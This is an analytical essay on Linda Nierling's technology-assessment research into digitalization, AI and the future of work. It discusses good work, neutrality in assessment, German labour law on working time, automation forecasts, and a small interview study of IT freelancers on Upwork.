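# Linda Nierling's technology assessment of AI and the future of work

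## Nierling's approach: technology assessment, good work and extended work

Linda Nierling is a social scientist at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. She studies how digital technology and, more recently, AI change work, and what would make those changes good for workers. Her field is technology assessment (TA), research into a technology's consequences that is meant to inform political and public decisions about it. Most of her empirical work on jobs concerns digitalization in general, and she has done fewer studies of AI itself.

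According to her ITAS staff profile, *Dr. Linda Nierling*, Nierling studied environmental sciences and business administration in Lüneburg and Zurich, took her diploma in 2005 and joined ITAS the same year. In 2011 she completed a doctorate at Goethe University Frankfurt with a thesis on recognition in sustainable forms of work. Her publications since then also cover assistive technologies for people with disabilities, work on online platforms, and deepfakes, the subject of a 2021 study that the European Parliament published.

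ITAS names Nierling as head of its research group "Digital Technologies and Societal Change". The group's page, ITAS's *Research group “Digital Technologies and Societal Change” (DigIT)*, lists Reinhard Heil as the only contact and does not list a head, but this is not enough to infer that the head has changed. Her current AI research is mostly about science as a workplace. She is a contact for the project described in ITAS's *Digital Transformation of Research (DiTraRe)*, and most of her 2026 talks listed there are about generative AI in research and in the governance of science.

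### Technology assessment and the place of work in it

A TA study looks for effects that a technology's developers did not intend or look for, and it usually ends with options for decision-makers. This is difficult from the start because, as EPTA's *Technology Assessment and Normativity*, a text from the European network of parliamentary TA bodies, points out, someone has to decide what counts as a positive or negative consequence, "and for whom?" For example, a warehouse robot that halves both injuries and the payroll can't be rated with a single score.

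ITAS does this work for universities, ministries and the public, and directly for parliament. It runs the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which studies technical questions for members of parliament and leaves the decisions to them. TAB's *Infrastruktursystem Staat und Verwaltung* (2026) belongs to a series on how well German infrastructure would withstand crises, with other reports on water, health, waste and finance. Nierling co-wrote a 2017 TAB report on digital communication at work. ITAS also advises the European Parliament.

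Work was once a central topic in TA but later faded from the field. IAS-STS's *Nierling, Linda* describes her project on the subject for a 2013 research stay in Graz. Nierling attributed the decline mainly to economic change, since scholars had associated the topic with industrial work and became less interested as the economy moved away from industry. New technologies still kept entering workplaces, and she called the relationship between technology and work "under analysed". She planned to return to the older studies, examine how TA, gender studies and science studies now treated work, and then turn to fields such as robotics and health care.

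Four years later, in *Informatisiert, vernetzt & effizient*, a talk at a Vienna conference, Krings, Moniz and Nierling (2017) gave a more specific reason for TA to return to the subject. They argued that changes in the character of paid work matter more than changes in the number of jobs. They also noted that researchers had hardly studied how people and machines interact in unspectacular trades such as retail, restaurants and farming.

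Much of the ITAS research on work is by Nierling's colleagues. Bettina-Johanna Krings leads the long-running project described in ITAS's *Work and technology*, and Nierling is on the team. Krings also leads the project described in ITAS's *Artificial Intelligence for Working and Learning in the Karlsruhe Region (KARL)*, whose listed team includes António Moniz and Philipp Frey but not Nierling. Krings is the sole author of a chapter on digital work and health, Krings (2026), in *Digitalisierung der Arbeit und die (neue) Qualität gesundheitlicher Belastungen in der Arbeitswelt*.

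### Does the technology decide?

Nierling and these colleagues share the sociotechnical premise that a technology and the social arrangements around it change work together, so nobody can predict the future of a job from the machine's specifications alone. ITAS writes that the current changes "can hardly be described in a causal model" that runs from technical innovation to the structure of work.

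The same scheduling software can give a supermarket cashier quite different working weeks, depending on how its use is negotiated and regulated. A chain whose investors want higher margins can use it to cut staffing to the minimum for each hour of the day. A works council, the elected body through which German employees share in company decisions, can bargain for two weeks' notice of every shift. A law on rest periods rules out some rosters.

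On the economic part, Krings and colleagues argued that digital information systems carry the logic of financial markets into the cost-cutting plans of individual firms, so that a company both drives rationalization and is subject to it. They also noted that the move away from traditional employment varies significantly between regions and countries. This variation is probably the best general evidence for the premise, since firms in all these places can buy much the same technology.

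The opposing view is that technical capability largely determines the outcome, even if people make the decisions. If a machine does a task as well as a person at a tenth of the cost, a firm that keeps the person has higher costs than its rivals, and in a competitive market it eventually follows them or closes. A works council can slow this down in one company, and a law can do so in one country, but customers can buy elsewhere. On this view, law and organization affect how fast the change happens and the terms on which people leave, while capability determines the end result. Hand-loom weaving and manual telephone switchboards disappeared from countries with very different unions and labour laws. AI strengthens the argument because displaced workers used to move to tasks that machines could not do, and a technology that can take on most cognitive tasks leaves fewer of those.

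Both sides can cite Marx. In 1847 he wrote that the hand-mill gives a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists, a blunt statement of technological determinism. ITAS draws instead on his idea of technology as a "productive force", which includes workers' knowledge and qualifications and the way a firm divides and organizes labour.

The capability argument seems strong on whether a task survives as paid human work in the long run. It is much less useful for explaining who receives the savings, how hard the remaining staff work, or how closely software monitors them, which are the kinds of outcomes Nierling mostly studies. The sociotechnical premise that many factors act together rules out very little, and it becomes testable only when a study identifies which factor changed which outcome. The two camps are also closer than their labels suggest. Krings and colleagues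 called technology the "key category" of change in paid work and said digital systems had sped up and fragmented work in every sector.

### Good work

If outcomes are partly open, an assessor needs some standard for calling one better than another. In German debates the usual standard is good work (*Gute Arbeit*), a trade-union and policy term for work of good quality. The German Trade Union Confederation has built a regular employee survey around the term, with questions about income, job security, physical and mental strain, and resources such as influence over one's own tasks.

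Counting jobs is not enough to assess whether a technology supports good work. A call centre that introduces an AI assistant and dismisses nobody may still fail on good work if agents now handle more calls per hour under closer supervision and have lost the discretion that made the job bearable. The elements of good work can also conflict (a safer job may pay less), and there are no agreed weights for trading one against another.

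### Extended work and recognition

Good work is a standard for jobs, but Nierling's thesis, published in 2013 as *Anerkennung in erweiterter Arbeit* ("Recognition in extended work"), starts from a wider idea of work. Extended work includes paid employment and unpaid activity such as care, volunteering and making things for oneself. In the book's subtitle, she presents this as an answer to the crisis of paid employment.

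The theory behind it comes from Axel Honneth, a German social philosopher who argues that people can form a healthy relationship with themselves only if others recognize them. He distinguishes three kinds of recognition: love and friendship, which give basic self-confidence; equal legal rights, which give self-respect; and social esteem for what someone contributes, which gives a sense of one's own worth. Work matters for esteem because modern societies measure contribution largely by achievement in paid employment. Someone who loses a job therefore loses esteem as well as income, and someone who spends thirty hours a week caring for a parent may get little esteem for this exhausting and necessary work.

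Nierling's background as an environmental scientist also shows here. A society that has to produce less to stay within ecological limits may need fewer hours of paid work, and it then matters a great deal whether people can find recognition outside a job. Nierling took this up in a 2012 article on unpaid work and degrowth, the idea that rich economies should deliberately shrink their use of resources. In 2020 she used recognition theory to examine the potential and limits of treating volunteering as work. "Digitalisation and concepts of extended work" (2021), a chapter she wrote with Krings for a book on employment in a post-growth economy, connects extended work with digital technology. She has continued to engage with post-growth thinking. In May 2026 she gave a seminar, announced in Postgrowth Lab's *Technology Assessment for the digital transformation* (2026), that moved from the risks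 of AI to alternative paths for digitalization.

An invented example shows what the wider concept of work changes. A woman works 40 hours a week at €25 an hour and earns €1,000. Automation then lets her do the same work in 30 hours. If she gets the ten hours back, she spends six caring for her father, three helping in a neighbourhood repair workshop, and one on scanning, booking and form-filling that companies used to pay their own staff to do. Her employer has three options.

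| Employer's choice | Weekly pay | Judged by paid employment alone | Judged by extended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours, same weekly pay | €1,000 | Same income, hourly pay up by a third | Nine more hours of care and repair, at no loss of income |
| 30 hours, same hourly pay | €750 | A loss of €250 a week | The same nine hours, but she bears the cost |
| 40 hours, a third more output, pay raised to match | €1,333 | The best result | No gain outside the job; her father's care is still undone |

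If only paid employment counts, the third option is clearly the best. If unpaid work counts too, the first becomes a serious rival, and the choice depends on whether €333 a week is worth more than six hours of care and three of repair. The concept of extended work gives those nine hours some value, but it doesn't provide a way to convert them into euros. Nor does it justify the second option, because she still has to pay her rent, however much her volunteering is valued.

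The tenth hour shows that unpaid activity is not always a gain. Krings and colleagues quoted the Dutch researchers Rinie van Est and Linda Kool as saying that information technology lets users become producers, but in many cases also turns them into unpaid employees of companies without their noticing. In Honneth's theory, it also matters whether anyone esteems the six hours of care, or whether her employer concludes that she is less committed than a colleague who stayed at 40 hours. Counting hours and euros leaves this out. If mostly women take on such care, a policy that frees time without changing what people esteem could widen the gap between the sexes.

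### Can an assessor favour good work?

Both concepts involve judgments about what ought to count, which can make an assessor look more like an advocate. Good work, for example, is a trade-union term. A parliament asks for TA because it wants advice that members of every party can use, but employers, or a party that puts growth or consumer prices first, would have reason to discount a study that adopted one side's standard from the start.

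Nierling has written about this problem at some length, mostly with Helge Torgersen, then at the Austrian Academy of Sciences. *Normativität in der Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Nierling and Torgersen 2019), their introduction to a journal issue, described neutrality as a myth of TA that has lost its spell. They argued that values enter both when TA advises politicians and when researchers make choices during a study. Another question is whether the field as a whole has a core of shared values.

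Nierling and Torgersen's historical case is the US Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972 to give Congress neutral assessments. It first aimed to improve policy for the common good, which critics saw as favouring the Democrats. It then tried strict neutrality, but its reports became detached from reality and it lost influence. It did better with a policy of balance that offered competing interests "something for everybody". In Europe, the British parliamentary office takes no position on anything, while the Danish Board of Technology used to issue its own recommendations. Nierling and Torgersen concluded that whether to take a position depends on strategy and context, not on the nature of TA. The US case partly supports them, but it also shows that an office can be harmed when politicians suspect it of partisanship.

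For the same issue, Nierling and Torgersen interviewed two colleagues who disagree, in "Balancing engagement and neutrality in technology assessment". Armin Grunwald, who then headed both ITAS and TAB, argued that TA must take sides for democracy and therefore must not take sides on particular technologies. In his view, a democratic TA has to include all the affected groups, which it can't do fairly if it has already sided with some of them. It may still reach a clear verdict, as long as the process is inclusive. Pierre Delvenne, a political scientist at the University of Liège, replied that TA is never neutral about either democracy or particular technologies, because the framing of a study already favours some futures over others.

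Delvenne's position gives the simpler defence of good work. Every assessor uses some standard, even one who measures only productivity, so it is more honest to declare it. Grunwald's position is harder to reconcile with support for good work than it first appears, because he said explicitly that TA cannot advocate the specific norms by which it judges a technology, and good work is such a norm.

Nierling and Torgersen proposed a compromise. They argued that an assessment must meet scientific standards in gathering and weighing facts, and must also consider the differing interests and world views of the people concerned. In their view, some value judgements are unavoidable, and assessors should negotiate and adjust them openly. The title of their 2020 book, "The neutral normativity of technology assessment", reflects this compromise. Nierling returned to the subject in "Normativität in der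 TA", a 2021 handbook chapter with Leonhard Hennen and Torgersen.

Applied to work, this suggests conditional findings. A study can report that a scheduling system raises output and takes away employees' control over their hours, then state that the loss of control counts against the system if one accepts good work as the standard. A reader who rejects the standard can still use the facts. This answers the charge of hidden bias reasonably well, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that a researcher who cares about good work will look harder for lost control than for lower prices. The remedy for that has to be the one Grunwald insists on, which is to include employers and customers in the process as well as unions.

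## Automation, changing tasks and skills

Nierling's main study of jobs included some of the interested groups, but not all. The Bundestag's Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment commissioned it from TAB, and the results appeared in April 2017 as TAB report 174, *Chancen und Risiken mobiler und digitaler Kommunikation in der Arbeitswelt* (Börner, Kehl and Nierling 2017). An advisory group met four times in Berlin to discuss interim findings. It included a future-of-work specialist from the metalworkers' union IG Metall, a manager from the digital industry association Bitkom, two members of the German Crowdsourcing Association, and people from foundations and a university. No listed member represented customers or crowd workers.

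The study synthesizes four commissioned expert reports: an overview of digital work by Stefan Kirchner, two reports on individual industries (one by a team at the University of Hohenheim, the other by the consultancy IFOK), and a legal analysis by Wolfgang Däubler. A partner organization, VDI/VDE-IT, added a scan of how occupations might change, based on interviews and a workshop with experts. Most of the figures on employees come from surveys that other organizations, including trade unions, ran between 2010 and 2014. The study covers smartphones, cloud computing and networked factories, and its findings predate generative AI.

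Digital work in this sense was already common by 2010, when slightly more than half of employees in Germany regularly used computers or the internet for a significant part of their working time. The share had risen by about 1.2 percentage points a year since 1991.

Nierling's assessment compared car making with information and communication (ICT) services, which together had over 1.67 million employees. Car making is an old manufacturing industry organized around shifts, while ICT is a young service industry organized around projects. ICT also served as a lead industry, on the assumption that changes to work would appear there early and reach other sectors later. The comparison can't really test this assumption, because most of the data describe each industry at a single point in time.

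### Two theses and one job

Börner and colleagues weighed two theses about which work machines take over first. According to the polarization thesis, jobs disappear mainly in the middle of the skill and wage range. Low-skilled work is hard to automate because much of it is practically complex, and highly skilled work because it is cognitively complex. According to the substitution thesis, machines replace routine tasks in general, and non-routine tasks gain in value.

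A mechatronics technician who keeps the robots in a car plant running works in one of the four occupations in the experts' scan, which the same three authors described in an interim article in TAB-Brief (2016). The technician has completed an apprenticeship and has no degree, so under the polarization thesis the whole job falls in the endangered middle. The substitution thesis can't be applied until someone has gone through the tasks. The following breakdown is illustrative.

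| Task | Substitution thesis | Protection under the polarization thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading machine values and logging them | Routine, so it goes first | None |
| Replacing a part on a fixed schedule | Routine, so exposed | Some, if the part is awkward to reach |
| Rewiring inside a cramped machine | Non-routine, so it stays | Practical complexity |
| Tracing an unfamiliar fault, partly by ear | Non-routine, and gains value | Practical and cognitive complexity |
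| Agreeing a repair stop with production and IT staff | Non-routine, and gains value | Cognitive complexity |

If the two routine tasks fill 15 hours of a technician's 40-hour week and machines take them over, each technician still has 25 hours of work. A plant with ten technicians then needs 250 hours of work a week instead of 400, so six or seven people can do the work. Whether the other three or four lose their jobs depends on factors neither thesis covers, such as whether the plant buys more robots that need maintenance or colleagues are about to retire.

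The experts behind the study disagreed about jobs operating and maintaining machines. Some expected networked factories to need more skilled people to make decisions, steer production and maintain machines. But in a scenario that Börner and colleagues also cited, machine operation and maintenance occupations were among those that would lose most.

### Why the authors gave no job forecast

The best-known forecast at the time came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford. In 2013 they estimated that 47% of US employees worked in occupations that digital technology was very likely to replace within 10 to 20 years. Holger Bonin and colleagues applied the calculation to Germany and got 42%.

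Börner and colleagues doubted both numbers. The estimates relied on experts, who tend to overrate what a technology can do. They also measured technical feasibility, but whether a firm automates also depends on profit, law and public acceptance. The US figure didn't carry over easily to a country with a different labour market and a strong apprenticeship system. Earlier waves of rationalization had also created jobs that combined tasks from several fields. A simple projection from existing occupations would have missed these jobs.

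Other forecasts for Germany differed even on whether employment would rise or fall. The Boston Consulting Group expected networked production to remove 610,000 manufacturing jobs by 2025 and create 960,000 in IT and data processing, a net gain of 350,000. Another team projected a net loss of 100,000 jobs by 2030. In a 2014 survey by the German chambers of commerce, 62% of firms expected digitalization to leave their headcount unchanged, 23% expected growth and 15% expected cuts.

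Leaving the net effect on employment open was reasonable on this evidence, but the confidence about the remedy is harder to explain. TAB's *Opportunities and Risks of Mobile and Digital Communication in the Workplace* (2017), the English summary, calls the risk to employment a challenge "mainly for education policy". That follows if the new jobs are more demanding than the old ones and there are enough of them for the people who retrain. Experts commonly expected the new jobs to be more demanding, but whether there would be enough of them is the question that had been left open. The summary mentions a machine tax and a basic income only as proposals under debate.

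### What the two industries had in common

Employment was growing in both industries, as TAB noted, and permanent full-time jobs were still the norm, although firms continued to use many agency workers and outside contractors. The data did not show the upheaval that many commentators had predicted. Across the German labour market, atypical employment (such as short part-time, fixed-term and agency jobs) rose from 13% of the workforce in 1991 to 22% in 2012. Standard jobs fell as a share of the total, but their number grew by 1.4 million between 2005 and 2011.

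Crowd work was rare among German firms, though the exact share is unclear. According to the summary of the full report, about 3% of German firms had used it by 2014, but the concluding chapter gives the same figure for ICT-service firms alone. The supply of crowd workers showed signs of growth, with the number registered on the German platform clickworker rising from 14,000 in 2010 to 464,000 in 2013. No representative data existed on how many people made a living from such work.

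The two industries differed most in how far work reached into private life.

| Share of all employees | ICT services | Car industry |
|---|---|---|
| Employer expects them to be reachable outside working hours | 67% | 46% |
| Employer expects this constantly or often | 28% | 12% |
| Can often fit working hours around private interests | 65% | 57% |
| Want fixed working hours | 55% | 77% |
| Want to work from home some of the time | 62% | 34% |

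(The text of the full report can give the impression that the 28% and 12% are shares of those who have to be reachable. The charts show that they are shares of all employees.)

ICT employees thus had somewhat more freedom over their hours but were on call more. Börner and colleagues found high job satisfaction among them but also a good deal of strain, with 47% reporting tiredness or exhaustion and about a quarter sleeping badly. The authors concluded that flexible work benefits employees only if they help decide how it is organized and can ignore messages in their free time without penalty. Car workers seem to have valued the protection of a fixed shift, and the authors worried that networked production would erode it.

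The technology for homeworking was ready, but people hardly used it. About 57% of ICT firms offered homeworking, but fewer than 12% of their employees took it up, and managers mostly objected that staff had to be present. The authors blamed company culture more than technical obstacles. The pandemic later tested this explanation unusually well, because employers suddenly had to drop the objection while the equipment stayed much the same. In the official figures that the authors used, about 11% of workers ever worked from home. The Federal Statistical Office put the share at about 24% for 2024.

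Employees in both industries reported growing pressure at work to a similar extent, which Börner and colleagues attributed mainly to economic and business processes that had been under way worldwide for years. This is the most contestable finding, but the comparison between industries gives it some support. If mobile technology were the main cause, pressure would probably have been clearly worse in ICT services, where employees were on call much more.

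But workers often saw a link with technology. In a 2016 union survey, 46% of employees in highly digitalized jobs said that digitalization had increased their workload, and only 9% said that it had reduced it. In the car industry, more than half associated new production technology and its demands with more stress. The effects of competition and technology are also hard to separate, since a firm under cost pressure may buy software to get more work out of each hour. To tell them apart, a study would have to follow firms that faced the same competition but adopted the technology at different times. The assessment had no such data.

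Skill needs in the two industries were converging, as both increasingly wanted people who could analyse data, protect it and understand a whole production process. The experts in the occupational scan saw no pressing need for new apprenticeships, because the existing training rules let instructors bring in new technology. They expected technicians to still need a solid grasp of mechanics or assembly. Vocational schools were a weaker point, because some had outdated equipment and teachers with little digital training.

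### The policy options and what German law did next

Training came first among the options. Börner and colleagues argued that public money was available, but that small firms and their employees often didn't know about the schemes or found them confusing. They therefore favoured simpler programmes and better advice over new programmes. They also wanted some recognition for skills that people learn on the job, which count for little in Germany because its labour market relies heavily on certificates. Germany has since acted on this by giving experienced workers without a formal qualification in their occupation a legal right, from 2025, to have their skills assessed.

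Nierling and her co-authors suggested that manufacturers should deliver devices with every recording function switched off, so that an employer who wanted to log activity would have to deliberately turn it on. They also wanted stronger co-determination, ideally covering self-employed people and crowd workers, whom works councils did not represent. They thought it premature to redefine crowd workers as employees before anyone knew how many there were or whether they depended on the income. To close such gaps in knowledge, official surveys would have to ask more precisely which technologies people use at work.

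Working time was the hardest problem. The German Working Hours Act normally limits the working day to eight hours, or ten if the average stays at eight, and requires eleven hours of rest between working days. Someone who leaves the office at 17:30, answers an urgent email at 22:30 and starts again at 8:00 has had only nine and a half hours of unbroken rest. On the authors' reading, this very common pattern breaches the Act.

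Employers wanted to abolish the eight-hour day, while unions wanted a right not to be contacted. Börner and colleagues leaned towards agreements within each company, with legal protection against the worst abuses. Volkswagen, for example, had stopped delivering email to many employees' work phones in the evening, and BMW let staff record work done outside the office as working time. The legal protections Börner and colleagues named were a right not to be contacted and a duty to log all digital working time and credit it to the employee. Because a complete record of when someone reads email can also be used for surveillance, they accepted logging only in a form compatible with data protection.

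The courts have since gone further than the legislature in requiring employers to record working time. In 2019 the European Court of Justice ruled that member states must require employers to set up a system for measuring daily working time. In 2022 the German Federal Labour Court held that employers already had this duty under existing safety law. The labour ministry drafted detailed rules on electronic records in 2023, but they did not pass. The governing parties promised such rules again in their 2025 coalition agreement. They also promised to replace the daily limit on hours with a weekly one, which is close to what employers had been asking for in 2017. Neither change had become law by the end of 2025.

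There was no general right to be unreachable either. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court decided that a paramedic had to read, in his free time, a text message setting the start of his next shift. His works agreement allowed such short notice. In practice, protection still depends heavily on what each company has agreed, as it did when Börner and colleagues wrote.

### The theses after generative AI

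The polarization thesis has held up poorly for highly skilled work. It assumes that cognitive complexity protects such work from automation, which can now be tested fairly directly. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for its newest model.

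That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. Agents still fall short on most of the projects, and a freelance project is easier to automate than a job because it has a clear brief and a defined end product. An employee also has to find out what the client wants, coordinate with colleagues and deal with whatever comes up next. The index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver online, so it doesn't measure whether practical complexity protects jobs, which is the other half of the polarization thesis. In 2026, the technician's wiring work in cramped spaces looks safer from automation than the engineer's task of writing reports about it.

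Börner and colleagues described tagging images and translating texts as typical tasks on crowd work platforms. Companies gave these tasks to people because people did them better than computers, but AI now does much of this work well.

German research on tasks supports the same conclusion. *Folgen des technologischen Wandels für den Arbeitsmarkt* (Grienberger, Matthes and Paulus, 2024), from the Institute for Employment Research, estimates the share of each occupation's tasks that computers or computer-controlled machines could already do. In 2022, 38% of employees subject to social insurance worked in occupations where that share exceeded 70%, up from 34% in 2019. The share of tasks that could be automated had risen most in highly skilled occupations. Like Frey and Osborne's estimate, this measures feasibility and is a poor guide to how many jobs firms will cut.

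Firms have become more pessimistic about jobs, though. In a 2025 survey by the ifo Institute in Munich, about 27% of German companies expected AI to reduce jobs in the next five years, and about 5% expected it to add them. In the chambers' 2014 survey, more firms had expected job gains than losses. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so they don't establish a trend, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

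Actual job losses are harder to attribute. The German car industry had 48,700 fewer employees in September 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of about 6%, according to the Federal Statistical Office. Weak demand, Chinese competition and the move to electric cars probably matter more here than AI. The growth that Börner and colleagues observed ended, mostly for the sort of economic reasons they thought an exclusive focus on technology would miss.

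The substitution thesis has held up better, but only if "routine" tasks can include difficult ones. Drafting a standard contract takes years of training, for example, but there are thousands of similar contracts for a model to learn from. However, if a task counts as routine whenever a machine turns out to be able to do it, the thesis can never be wrong, and it can't help a 19-year-old choose an apprenticeship. The assessment's advice to look at activities within an occupation, rather than at whole industries, seems more useful now than either thesis.

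### Research as a workplace

Nierling has since turned to her own highly skilled occupation, research. The DiTraRe project, a collaboration between the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the information institute FIZ Karlsruhe, studies how digital tools change research, using cases such as electronic laboratory notebooks in chemistry and AI in biomedical engineering. In 2025, Nierling and colleagues published work on how digitalization changes scientific workflows and on publishers' rules for generative AI.

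Research suits a task-by-task approach because its steps differ so much. A language model can search the literature, write analysis code and draft a paper, but many publishers refuse to list an AI system as an author and require researchers to disclose its use, on the grounds that somebody has to answer for the result. These rules reserve one task, taking responsibility, for humans, regardless of what the technology can do. Theories of polarization and substitution leave out such rules because they deal only with what machines can do.

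The rule protects the role of author but not necessarily that of the research assistant who used to clean the data. If junior scientists learned to judge results by cleaning data, a laboratory that automates the cleaning has to find another way to train them. Researchers have more say than most workers over which tools they adopt, so lessons from the laboratory will only partly apply to a car plant or a call centre.

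## Worker autonomy on platforms and with AI assistance

Work autonomy is the control workers have over how, when and on what terms they work. Having a say over their tools is only one part of it. For people who find work through online platforms, the most important parts are choosing their hours, methods and clients, and having influence over the rules.

Suppose a freelance programmer gets her clients through a platform. She can start at noon, write the code her own way and turn down clients she distrusts. Then the platform company, without consulting her, changes its search ranking to give more weight to quick replies. Her profile drops from the first page of results to the sixth, and the invitations stop. To regain her position, she starts answering messages at midnight, so she loses some control over her hours too, although no one has ordered her to work then.

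Because of this knock-on effect, influence over the rules probably deserves more attention than it gets. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Service Work*, a dissertation on care and banking staff, Glock (2024) distinguishes autonomy over tasks, methods, criteria, scheduling, working time, location and interaction. Criteria autonomy, which usually means a say in the standards by which others judge one's work, comes closest to influence over the rules. The 2017 TAB report similarly found that flexible hours benefit only employees who help decide how to organize them.

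### IT freelancers in the 1990s and on Upwork

Nierling's main study of worker autonomy on platforms is about crowd work, paid work that an online platform assigns and organizes, usually for self-employed people. The software involved consists of ratings and search rankings, not generative AI. In *IT Freelancers as Knowledge Workers*, Nierling, Krings and Küstermann (2023) asked whether IT freelancers on platforms still have the freedom their occupation promised in the 1990s.

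They framed the question in terms of "opening and closing processes", which lower or raise the barriers that keep people out of politics and good jobs. The idea goes back to Ralf Dahrendorf, a German sociologist who described how inequalities of income, schooling and culture quietly create these barriers.

The literature on the 1990s suggests that IT work offered new opportunities for autonomy. Companies had flat hierarchies and few formal career paths, customers paid self-employed specialists well, and firms that needed creative people gave them freedom. But researchers at the time also found self-exploitation and insecurity. The hypothesis was that platforms have since removed many of these opportunities.

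Nierling and colleagues interviewed four IT workers in Germany who were active on Upwork, a large US freelancing platform. For background, they also interviewed six experts: three trade unionists, a labour market researcher, and representatives of the Crowdsourcing Association and Bitkom. The interviews took place by video between May and July 2020. The study was part of Crowdwork21, an EU-funded project that ran from 2019 to 2021 with partners in Germany, Hungary, Portugal and Spain.

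| Worker | Use of Upwork | Hourly rate | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, computer science graduate | About half of his projects | Well over €50 | Continue |
| 2, largely self-taught game designer | About half of his projects | Began below €20, now about half of Worker 1's | Continue |
| 3, programmer with a full-time job | Short projects for extra income | Mostly two thirds of Worker 1's, sometimes far less | Start a business |
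| 4, recent graduate who lost his job in the pandemic | Full-time | Began at less than a third of Worker 1's, slightly more since | Find a regular job |

Workers 3 and 4 had recently moved to Germany, according to the article's text. (Its table lists Workers 2 and 4 as the non-Germans.)

### How ratings control access, pay and exit

Algorithmic management uses software features such as ratings and search rankings to allocate, direct and judge work. On Upwork, it begins to matter as soon as a worker registers. Registering is easy because the company doesn't require a degree, and this has led to a large surplus of workers. Nierling and colleagues cite Graham and Anwar, who counted almost 1.9 million searchable workers on Upwork, of whom only about 128,000 (7%) had earned money there.

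Clients on Upwork can't read every profile, so they rely on the search results and the scores. A profile shows a job success score (the share of projects completed successfully), up to five stars for each project, and the worker's total hours and earnings on the platform. Workers can also list outside jobs, but these don't count towards the ratings or move a profile up the search results, so a programmer with ten years of experience elsewhere still starts with no ratings.

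Newcomers to a platform can wait for a job at the rate they want or charge less to find work sooner. Worker 1 applied for about 18 months, while freelancing outside the platform, before he got his first job, but he earned an above-average rate from the start. Worker 2 found work quickly at under €20 an hour and has since more than doubled his rate. Worker 4, who had just finished a master's degree, accepted transcription jobs to build a profile and wrote a script that did half the typing.

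Newcomers to platforms probably have fewer simple jobs on which to build a record than they did then, because AI can now do more of this work. It transcribes well, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest model succeeded on about 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Workers with a good score feel pressure to keep it, because they can't hide a project that went badly. Worker 2 had never had a bad review but worried that an unpleasant client would take revenge if he walked out. Worker 3, who had the lowest score of the four, sometimes cut his rate to attract customers until his score recovered. Worker 1 didn't mind clients in distant time zones, but it annoyed him that his statistics suffered if he took more than five hours to answer an invitation. He therefore had to deal with night-time requests early in the morning.

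The score also makes leaving a platform expensive, because freelancers usually can't take it with them. A freelancer who earns €50 an hour with a record but could get only €20 without one loses €30 for every hour worked until they build a new one. At 30 hours a week for six months, that comes to about €23,000.

Upwork's indifference to degrees helped the self-taught Worker 2 enter the trade, but it also made Worker 4's master's degree almost worthless on the platform. Nierling and colleagues count it as both a benefit and a drawback, which suggests that it's more useful to ask whom a rule helps than to label the rule good or bad.

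### Disputes and isolation

Three of the four workers had taken a dispute to Upwork. Worker 4's client changed the specification after they had agreed on a fixed price. He asked for €100 more, the client refused, and Upwork told him that his options were limited. When a client demanded a refund from Worker 3, citing poor quality, an Upwork employee looked at the work and rejected the demand. Upwork closed Worker 1's project after the client stopped replying. The researchers considered these results mostly satisfactory, which seems fair. However, no outside body was involved, and a worker who objects to the ranking itself can complain only to Upwork, which designed it.

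None of the four freelancers could name a union active in freelancing or crowd work, although IG Metall had opened its membership to self-employed crowd workers in 2016. None had met another Upwork freelancer in person. Upwork announces changes to its ranking in an online forum, where they attract hundreds of comments. Its staff often say that a change responds to users' feedback, but Nierling and colleagues could not check this. The forum is the closest these workers come to influencing the rules, and the company decides what to do with their comments.

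Freelancers also want different platform rules. Worker 1 wanted a platform like Upwork that admitted only people from wealthy countries, and Worker 2 wanted a ban on price dumping. Either measure would hurt workers in poorer countries, for whom the platform may be the best market available.

### How much four interviews can support

Nierling and colleagues concluded that closing processes are much more prominent in everyday crowd work than the advantages. Four interviews are weak evidence for this. All four workers were men, because the team had trouble recruiting women. The researchers also looked for active profiles, so they missed people who had given up, and the study may well understate how hard it is to get into crowd work.

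The workers were more positive than the conclusion. They valued access to a global market and the chance to learn new techniques. They could choose the length of their projects and were satisfied with how many they got. Workers 1 and 2 preferred freelancing even though regular employment would have paid far more.

I would put less weight still on the historical contrast.

It compares research on a whole occupation during a boom with four people on one platform. A better test would compare these four with IT freelancers in 2020 who found their clients offline. The account of how the ratings work is more convincing, because men with quite different careers described much the same pressures.

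Larger surveys support the workers' view that the freedom is valuable. *Job Autonomy and Job Satisfaction of Crowdworkers*, a survey of 941 people in South Korea, linked greater autonomy to greater job satisfaction. In *Understanding the viability conundrum in online crowdwork*, van Zoonen and Sivunen used data from 581 crowd workers and found that dependence on the income and inadequate pay made the work harder to sustain, but that autonomy reduced this effect.

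Other research is more sceptical. *Autonomy's Mirage* (2025) treats autonomy as a promise that entices people into crowd work, and examines how autonomy and dependence together shape frustration and perceptions of fairness. In *Selling the self*, Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025) contrast the American story of the self-made entrepreneur with the experience of platform workers.

These findings are compatible if they concern different parts of autonomy. *A Typology of Autonomy in Gig Work* (2026) separates perceived autonomy, a worker's sense of freedom, from structural and negotiated autonomy. A freelancer can truthfully report in a survey that they have a lot of freedom over their hours and still have no say over the ranking. Dependence on the platform also seems to matter. Workers 1 and 2 had other clients and Worker 3 had a salary, while Worker 4, who worked full-time through Upwork, had the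 lowest pay and lost his dispute.

### Recommendations and the Platform Work Directive

Crowdwork21 aimed to help crowd workers organize and involved unions in its research. The publications listed by ITAS show that its German cases also covered food delivery and the taxi associations' successful legal action against Uber. The project published recommendations for Germany in 2021. Nierling and colleagues ended their 2023 article by calling for a trustworthy reputation that is valid across platforms, and for ethical criteria for algorithms, such as transparency and fairness. They also wanted researchers to evaluate everyday matters such as fees, task instructions and dispute resolution, and to develop new forms of governance with crowd workers, unions and employers.

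The portable reputation is the most useful of these ideas because it would directly make leaving a platform easier. However, the proposals contain little about who would make platform companies accept it, which is a role for legislation.

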